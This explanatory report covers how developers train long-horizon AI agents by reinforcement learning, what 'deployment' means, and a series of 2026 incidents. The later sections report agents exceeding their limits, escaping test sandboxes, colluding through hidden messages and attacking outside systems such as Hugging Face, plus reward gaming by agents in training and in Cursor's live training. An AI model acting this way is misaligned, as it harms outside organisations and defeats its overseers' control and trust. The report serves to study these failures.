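# Developing agentic AI capability without deploying autonomous agents

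## What it means to have the capability and not deploy the agent

Early in 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could independently complete a software task that would take a skilled person a full day. In April, the company announced in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available.

A developer can train a model without putting it to work. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, Mythos Preview was the first major language model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 whose maker delayed general release for fear that it would disrupt society. GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs, and the fear proved overblown. The models that developers held back in 2026 could write, run and correct programs for hours. A developer that withholds such a model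 from its customers may still find it very useful.

### The skill and the agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an AI agent when someone runs it in a loop, using software called a scaffold. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. The model reads the result and chooses the next action, continuing towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Agentic capability is the trained ability to complete long, multi-step tasks with tools, and a model has it whether or not anyone builds a scaffold for it.

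Researchers measure a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, introduced the usual measure of how long a task a model can handle. This measure, the 50% task-completion time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It then has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In the 2025 paper, the time horizon was around 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3, and the horizon of leading models had doubled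 about every seven months since 2019.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, since METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts agents at several times human speed on the tasks they complete. Quantity alone does not make a task long either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A long-horizon task is therefore one connected piece of work that would take a skilled person hours or days, in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

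So the statement that a model can do a day of software work is narrower than it sounds. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and the human comparison is a newcomer to the project, not an employee who knows the code. Even at the stated length, success is inconsistent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon may be far shorter in other kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put it 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are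 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as harder and harder to measure.

A time horizon describes a model's skill but not what anyone allows the model to do. To measure one, METR has to connect the model to a scaffold, give it tools and set it a goal. METR can take all of these away when the test ends, and the skill remains in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group Apollo Research, uses the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities through which an AI system can affect the world, and sorts the associated permissions into three loose groups. Access permission lets a system read a company's code or use its computing clusters. Write permission lets it create new things, such as the code for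 training a later model. Execute permission lets it set things going, for instance by adding its own code to the company's live repository. The report calls the scheme imprecise, and the groups do overlap, but it shows that a developer grants an agent's powers piece by piece.

The same model weights can be used in very different systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts a customer chatbot, which cannot run code on its maker's servers, with an internal research system that may read private code and launch training runs. The same model could power both, but the systems differ in what people have connected to the model and asked it to do.

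### Five states of a trained model

A trained model can be in any of five states, which differ in who runs it and what happens to its work.

| State | Who runs the model | What comes of its work | Do people call it "not deployed"? | Held in reserve? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored | Nobody | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Tested only | The developer's evaluators and invited outside testers | Scores and findings about the model | Yes | Yes |
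| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | Code, data and research that the developer uses | Often | No |
| Limited release | Chosen outside organisations | Work that those organisations use | Often | No |
| Public deployment | Customers in general | Whatever customers want, within the terms of use | No | No |

A model counts as held in reserve only if nobody, inside the developer or outside it, puts it to work. Everyday usage is much looser, as Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026, and offered access to partners in April. Understanding AI counted about 50 partner organisations. Anthropic's employees had been using the model for six weeks when the public learned that it would not get access. Stix and colleagues report similar earlier delays at OpenAI, which had GPT-4 available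 internally for six months before release and kept its speech model Voice Engine inside the company for more than a year. They add that companies disclose so little about internal use that any list of cases will be short.

The boundary between testing and internal deployment is harder to draw than the table suggests. In their April 2025 report, Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Read literally, this includes laboratory tests, since the testers are employees with access. Kwon and Casper use nearly the same wording but add that an internally deployed system is performing tasks and generating value, which distinguishes it from a tool still in development. Their addition supplies a workable criterion, which is whether anybody relies on the output. A model that repairs a planted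 fault in a copy of software, for a score, is being tested. If the same model repairs a real fault in the company's product and the repair goes live, the company has deployed it internally, even if the engineers mostly wanted to see how it would do. In practice testing and internal deployment overlap, because developers may learn much of what a system can do by using it in their daily work.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described two unreleased models, one apparently close to being held in reserve and the other deployed internally. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understood that "Model 1" would not be widely deployed inside or outside the company, which leaves room for some use. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, reported that staff used "Model 2" "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, though the company had no plans to release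 it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release them. The lack of a release plan therefore doesn't show that a model is idle. Many models probably do sit unused in storage after ordinary research, but it would be much more unusual for a developer to keep its *best* model there.

Versions of one model can be in different states at the same time. Anthropic later released a single new model in two configurations. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 had a more restricted release. Developers also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards and comply with any request, for research and testing while customers get the version with safeguards.

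Lawmakers and companies have not settled on one meaning of "deploy". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the risks of internal use fall under a separate requirement to publish a safety framework. In Kwon and Casper's reading, the European Union's AI Act appears to cover a company that puts a system into service for its own use, whereas the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would be enforced only when a system leaves the company. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

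Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, separates "publicly deployed" from "internally deployed" models. Anthropic commits to risk reports on internal models only where they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, which includes at least any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* sets a stricter standard, under which a developer should write a report whenever it uses a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, because outsiders see so little of that use. Because the meaning of "deployed" varies this much, a company can truthfully deny that it has deployed a model while hundreds of its employees run it as an agent all day.

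### Why a developer might keep the skill and leave it unused

A developer may keep a trained model in storage as insurance, so that it can respond quickly if a rival starts to use or sell strong agents. It may also want the model for research, since some of the ways a capable agent goes wrong may appear only in a capable agent. Anthropic gave a similar reason for documenting Mythos Preview in detail. It wanted to learn about the model while building the next generation for general use and the safeguards to go with it. A developer may also want time. Anthropic's partners, for example, are using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software before models of similar skill reach the general public.

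None of this, however, is a clean example of a reserve. Anthropic learned about Mythos Preview partly by using it, and it sought time for the defenders by using the model on their behalf too. Safe Superintelligence is not a clean example either. The company says that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Stix and colleagues infer that all of its earlier systems will very probably stay inside the company, but the company could still use them heavily there. Motives for withholding a model from the public are easier to find on record than a case of a leading developer not using its strongest model.

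A developer could avoid the whole problem by never training the skill, but that is a different policy. The developer would have no strong agent to study or to deploy if a rival moved ahead, and no finished model for a thief to copy or a later management to switch on. Once a model has the skill, deploying it as an agent takes little more work. METR typically needs a week or two, sometimes more, to fit a new model with a suitable scaffold, run about a thousand attempts at its tasks and check the results, and a developer that knows its own model should be able to connect it faster than that. The older argument over whether to build AI as a tool that answers or an agent that acts is largely about which systems to make in the first place. A developer that holds the capability in reserve has already made a system that can act, and has to keep deciding not to deploy it.

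Whether a developer can build the capability without deploying the agent depends first on whether training can be kept apart from acting, since a model acquires long-horizon skill by attempting long tasks with real tools. It also depends on whether the developer will leave the finished model unused when its own engineers and researchers stand to gain most from it. In November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Such a policy would withhold the agents from customers but leave them running inside the company. Finally, it depends on whether outsiders will let a leading developer hold back, since competitors may release similar models within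 months, and investors and governments have their own reasons to want the model in use.

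## How long-horizon skill is trained, and what turns the model into an agent

Developers teach a model long-horizon skill mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Before RL, the model learns to predict text from a large number of documents and to imitate worked examples, including some records of agents using tools. It needs this earlier training because RL strengthens behaviour the model already shows occasionally. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a "cold start" in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek prompts the model to mix reasoning with tool calls. The resulting behaviour is unreliable, but the model occasionally completes a task properly, and RL can reinforce those successes.

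### One cycle of training

Each task comes in a training environment, along with tools, simulated surroundings, and a grader that scores the model's result. An environment for software work might contain a copy of a real project with a known bug, a command line, and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. The developer runs the environment in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep the model's actions from affecting outside systems.

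*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the system that runs DeepSeek's sandboxes, divides the training cycle into three stages. In the first, called the rollout, the current model makes one complete attempt at a task, reading files, running commands and looking at the output until it finishes. The training software then scores the attempt from signals such as the share of tests passed. Finally, an algorithm updates the model's weights, and the updated model makes the next attempts.

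*Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, defines the rollout formally. The model receives a question Q and works through T turns. In each turn t, it writes its reasoning Iₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ, such as the output of a command. It then gives a final answer, and the grader scores only that answer, returning a reward R of 1 or 0.

The update has to turn these ones and zeros into changes to billions of weights. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, its "advantage" Aᵢ is:

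Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If a model makes eight attempts and two succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Rarer outcomes get advantages of larger magnitude, so if only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65. DeepSeek-V3.2's version doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure in the first case.

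The algorithm next makes the tokens (words and parts of words) of above-average attempts more likely, and those of below-average attempts less likely. In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu gives the objective it used for reasoning tasks. Apart from a correction for small differences between its training and sampling software, each token contributes:

min(r × Aᵢ, clip(r, 0.8, 1.28) × Aᵢ)

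Here r is the token's probability under the weights now in training, divided by its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. Training averages these contributions over the tokens of each attempt and then over the group, and adjusts the weights to raise the average. The clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.28. Once a token from a successful attempt has become 28% more likely, making it more likely still does not raise the average, which limits how much one lucky batch can change the model.

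If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, however much computing it used. Tasks therefore have to be near the limit of the model's ability. Zhipu used groups of 32. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, little more than a quarter of such groups would include a success. At 0.1%, about 3% would.

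Developers filter their tasks by difficulty. For one set of artificial tasks, DeepSeek had its model try each task 100 times and kept only those it solved at least once. For mathematics and science, Zhipu chose problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could solve. Such a filter goes out of date as the model improves, so the developer has to keep finding harder tasks.

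### What length adds

Long tasks go through the same cycle as short ones, but a small error rate per step matters much more. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 99.9%, it is about 0.90.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps. A model with accuracy p on each step can complete roughly ln(s) / ln(p) steps with success rate s. For a success rate of one half, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that would barely register on a test of single steps therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. On this account, the exponential growth METR measured in time horizons is compatible with ever smaller gains in accuracy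 per step.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues call both assumptions simplifications, and their experiments contradicted the first. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words and had them keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had kept fewer than half of its running totals free of mistakes.

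Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history the models saw. Models made more errors when the history contained more errors, and larger models had the same weakness. Models that reason at length before answering mostly did not. In a test of how many steps a model could execute in a single turn, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode completed more than 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

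Assuming that an agent never corrects itself creates an error in the opposite direction. A software agent that breaks something can see the failed test and repair the damage, so one wrong step need not ruin the task. Developers train models to recover this way. Zhipu kept the mistakes in its example attempts but excluded them from the text the model learned to imitate, so the model could learn the repair without learning the mistake.

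Longer rollouts also make the reward sparser. In a talk published by AI Engineer about Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor, the speaker said rollouts run to hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens, with hundreds of tool calls. A pass-or-fail grader gives each entire rollout a single reward of one or zero. Basic GRPO then assigns the same advantage to every token in the rollout, so it reinforces a pointless detour in a successful rollout as much as the step that solved the problem.

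Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the methods, treats it as the main bottleneck in RL for language models and finds that it gets harder when models go from giving single answers to acting over many turns. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes one remedy, in which another model or a set of fixed rules scores the intermediate steps. This gives the model more frequent feedback, but the feedback is only as good as the scores. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with written feedback as well as numerical feedback. When the model called a tool wrongly, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the team inserted a hint about better calls and used the corrected output to teach it.

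A long task must also fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Zhipu extended GLM-5's window in stages, from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 and then 200,000. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a window of 128,000 tokens, and over 20% of its web-search test cases exceeded that limit. DeepSeek therefore cleared space whenever the window was 80% full. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the model scored 51.4 without clearing space. It scored 60.2 when it summarised its progress and started afresh, and 67.6 when the software deleted all earlier tool calls.

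Larger context windows reduce the need for such measures. The Chinese company Moonshot, writing as Kimi (2026), reports that its K3 model, which has a one-million-token window, scored 91.2 on the same test with clearing and 90.4 without it. Researchers have also tried to train agents to manage memory. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which one agent learns to manage an external store of notes while another uses the notes to answer.

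Finally, long rollouts slow training. Some attempts finish in minutes and others take hours, and if the update has to wait for the slowest, expensive processors sit idle. Zhipu generated attempts and updated the weights on separate machines, so that neither process had to wait. Moonshot pauses unfinished attempts once a set fraction has finished and resumes them in the next cycle, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The weights may then change partway through an attempt, and the algorithm has to allow for that.

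### Where the tasks come from

DeepSeek's list of the agent tasks used for V3.2 gives an idea of the quantities.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Tools and surroundings | Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Artificial |
| Software engineering | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| General, such as travel planning | 4,417 | Artificial | Artificial |

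For the software tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of reported problems from GitHub, each paired with the code change that resolved it. An agent installed the software and ran its tests. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the known code change made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing else.

For the general tasks, which needed no such record, an agent gathered data into a database, wrote tools for querying it, and proposed a simple task together with a solution and a program to check answers. It then made the task harder in steps. In one example, the model must plan three days of travel from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, under a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A valid plan is hard to find but easy for a program to check. DeepSeek produced 1,827 environments this way. On a sample of 50 of the tasks, an earlier DeepSeek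 model succeeded on the first attempt 12% of the time, and GPT-5, the best outside model, succeeded 62% of the time.

Other developers do similar work. Zhipu built more than 10,000 software-engineering environments for GLM-5. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes planting new bugs in software that already had a working environment. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 fully synthetic environments. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also includes environments in which a neural network generates the world's responses to the agent.

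Running all this takes a very large number of sandboxes. One unit of DeepSeek's system, with about 160 machines, starts some three million a day and has had more than 380,000 open at once. A single job may request 32,000. The typical sandbox lasts about 15 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tens of thousands of sandboxes running at once. According to codepointer, Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes while training and evaluating K3.

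The graders need as much care as the tasks, because RL rewards whatever scores well, including cheating. Moonshot's grader for GPU code penalises a model for storing earlier inputs or lowering numerical precision to make its code look faster. Web projects score zero if they don't build or if the model faked the result.

Skill learned on artificial tasks transfers at least partly to unfamiliar environments. DeepSeek started with a version of V3.2 trained only by imitation and applied RL using only the artificial general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tool-use tests whose environments were not in its training. RL on code and search alone brought no improvement on those tests, so a developer cannot count on coding practice to produce a good general agent.

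Gains between successive models can be large. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, compared with 54.4% for its immediate predecessor. The two models also differ in design, so the gain can't be attributed to RL alone.

### Whether training needs real users

None of this training requires customers. DeepSeek states that the prompts for its search, software and code-running tasks did not come from user interactions, though it added some of its existing data on helpful answers to bring the search training closer to real use. The training still depends on records of what people wanted and what satisfied them, such as GitHub bug reports and the accepted fixes. But that material is already public, and a developer can use it without giving anyone access to the model.

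Cursor has tried both approaches and compares them in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that simulation has worked very well for coding because software can closely reproduce a programmer's computer. The user is much harder to reproduce, and models that simulate users get them partly wrong.

Cursor therefore also trains Composer on live use. It releases a version to users, collects billions of tokens from their interactions and turns their responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, runs its tests on the new version and releases it. In a controlled comparison with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

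These figures are modest, and they are the closest Cursor's account comes to measuring the gap between simulation and real use. They measure what live training added to a model that simulation had already made useful, and the simulation may have missed more than that. They also come from fairly short interactions, in which Cursor typically has the user's reaction within an hour. On tasks that run for many hours, reactions will be rarer, but Jackson and colleagues expect them to be clearer because the user will be judging finished work.

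Live training has its own problems. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from being scored. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues think such tricks are more likely in live training but easier to catch, because real users complain when the work doesn't get done.

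A model trained without users seems to lack mostly a sense of what they want. Moonshot warns of "excessive proactiveness" in K3, which it attributes to training on long and difficult tasks. When an instruction is ambiguous, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. A grader that checks only the final result gives a model little reason to ask for clarification. Moonshot also admits that K3's user experience is noticeably worse than that of the best American models, even though K3 comes close to them on many tests.

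A developer that wants agentic capability without deploying autonomous agents can tolerate this loss. It can train most of the long-horizon skill in simulation, at least where a program can check the work. It can also learn what users want from the weaker models it sells, and apply some of those lessons to the stronger one.

### From trained weights to a working agent

Trained weights become an agent once someone adds a scaffold, permission to use tools, a goal and computing power. For the strongest models, the scaffold is surprisingly easy to add.

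mini-SWE-agent is a free scaffold from the researchers who created SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real faults from GitHub. According to SWE-agent, their project for coding agents, it takes about 100 lines of Python for the agent itself and a bit more to connect the model and the sandbox. The model gets a command line and a simple loop, with no special tools. SWE-bench announced in July 2025 that mini-SWE-agent had solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with the same scaffold, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Opus 5 took under ten minutes and $1.29 per problem. The scaffold was still about 100 lines long, so the improvement came almost entirely from the models.

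More elaborate scaffolds do help. The table compares plain scaffolds with the developers' own products, using results from Moonshot, the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench (a test of command-line work), and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

| Model | Test | Plain scaffold | Developer's own scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | DeepSWE | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.4% | 83.1% |
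| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-Bench Pro | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | SWE-Bench Pro | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The gap is within the margin of error for Fable 5 but large for the small GPT models, and the Center for AI Safety found a gap of 25% for the older GPT-5. The choice of scaffold can therefore matter a good deal, but it seems to matter less for the strongest models, which are the ones a developer might withhold.

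A developer that has trained a model by RL already has a suitable scaffold, because every rollout needed one. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in a simulated version of its own product. Moonshot trained K3 in a configurable scaffold that could imitate several products, including its own Kimi Code and its competitors' Claude Code and Codex. The developer also knows the model's quirks. For example, K3 may become highly unstable if the scaffold doesn't return all of its earlier reasoning to it. Someone who stole the weights of a secret model would have to discover its quirks by trial and error.

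Permissions are technically simple too. In DeepSeek's system, the request that opens a sandbox also sets its memory, its time limit and the outside services it may reach. In one example, a single line allows one public library of software packages and blocks another. For real work, a company has to add passwords and access to live systems. A careful company will want to review that first, which may well take longer than the programming. Setting the goal takes only a written instruction, which on SWE-bench is little more than the text of a bug report.

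Computing power is the only physical requirement. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, which is a lot for a university department but very little for a leading developer. According to codepointer, Moonshot needed a few hundred graphics processors for a single RL experiment with K3's full context window. A developer that can train such a model can run some copies of it whenever it likes, though it has to take the accelerators from other work. Serving millions of customers may take far more hardware than the developer can spare.

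How long activation takes therefore depends on what the developer wants. Cursor takes about five hours to collect user data, retrain and test Composer, and put the new version into service. A developer with a finished model and a system already in place could skip the retraining and plausibly have a few agents working on its own code within the day. Properly measuring what they can do would add the week or two that METR usually needs, and a public product would take longer still because it needs extra capacity and safeguards. Moonshot began using K3 before training had ended, and an early version did most of the team's work on optimising its graphics-processor code.

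## Why training and testing already involve acting

A model being trained as an agent already acts on a real computer in every rollout. Files it deletes are gone, and network requests it sends reach other machines unless something blocks them. Only the sandbox keeps these actions from affecting other people. Deciding not to release the model doesn't limit these actions, because that decision governs what happens to the weights after training.

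Developers isolate their agents to different degrees. DeepSeek's web-search agents used real search tools and so had contact with the outside world by design. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes partial isolation, in which the company turned off internet access for some tasks but let the model install certain software packages through a service it ran internally. When a neural network simulates the agent's environment, the agent cannot reach anyone, but the simulation cannot show whether a program really runs, which a software grader has to check.

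### Why long tasks strain isolation

Long tasks need more from outside the sandbox than short ones. A model can solve a mathematics problem without a network, but to repair a large program it may have to install other people's software, and it could escape the sandbox through any connection that allows this.

Running so many rollouts also makes rare failures routine. At one DeepSeek unit's rate of three million sandboxes a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about three times daily. Developers also can't check so many tasks by hand. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that, at the scale of the company's training runs, unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was producing training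 environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, and it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and graders that a model could cheat.

If a task is broken, a model may be able to earn the reward only by illegitimate means, and rewarding it can reinforce that behaviour. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to give a social-media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of parts of the computer unrelated to its task, changed the time and earned the reward.

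Earlier models caused less trouble here because they gave up sooner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that they would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, while a newer model, designed to work for very long periods, often kept trying. In one internal test, the newer model spent an hour getting past a restriction to publish results that OpenAI had told it to share only inside the company. A developer can't simply train this persistence away, because a model needs it to complete long tasks.

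Tests of dangerous skills make isolation even harder, because testers often handle a model in a more dangerous form than customers ever will. To find out the most a model can do, testers switch off the filters that would normally block an attack, and they may give it far more computing power than a customer would get. After the July incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions of its ChatGPT product could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

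### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main cause was an internal research model, which OpenAI (2026), in an update to its first disclosure, called a prototype never intended for release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI's accounts describe training and testing the prototype but no productive use of it. If nobody relied on its work, the prototype attacked an outside organisation while OpenAI was holding it in reserve.

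The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Although OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, they found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, studied the episode at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. By then the agents could already produce the required answers by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, so that their answers would pass as legitimate. They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

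OpenAI traced the behaviour to training runs that began in May. On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May an agent had gained unintended internet access. OpenAI then reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the prototype and found that agents probed their surroundings beyond the limits of their tasks more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Training had reinforced some of this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the prototype more likely to act the same way in tests.

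OpenAI is right to say "may", because the review shows two things rising together in one run. The evidence about events in May also comes only from OpenAI. Forlini notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

An experiment at Anthropic makes the link to training more credible. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it was possible to cheat, then tested it in simulations where another language model invented the result of every action. The model went much further than it had before the extra training, breaking out of its simulated sandbox and attacking simulated outside companies. The experiment shows that faulty environments can have this effect, but it doesn't establish how large the effect usually is, because ordinary training contains a much smaller share of them.

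OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the messages meant. On 19 July a security alert prompted a proper investigation. The next day, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier.

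OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. It also delayed its frontier RL runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a reaction to Hugging Face specifically, since it was also worried about the hacking skills of a forthcoming model, Astra.

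### Incidents in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, making up three incidents, a model broke into real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of runs that the first search had missed. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

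Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

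In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September, it had changed its mind, and its researchers thought that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. When they replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the setting was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most replays.

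The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do. It found no resulting harm.

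In August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. METR's broader list has 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but these include agents that faked results or went against a user's wishes, and many may have affected nobody outside.

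How often agents behave this way depends heavily on the conditions. In AISI's exercise, agents went out of bounds in about 8% of runs. They had open internet access and a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. In Anthropic's first review, fewer than one run in 20,000 led to a break-in. Neither figure can be used as a general rate for agents in training.

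### METR's warning and the reply to it

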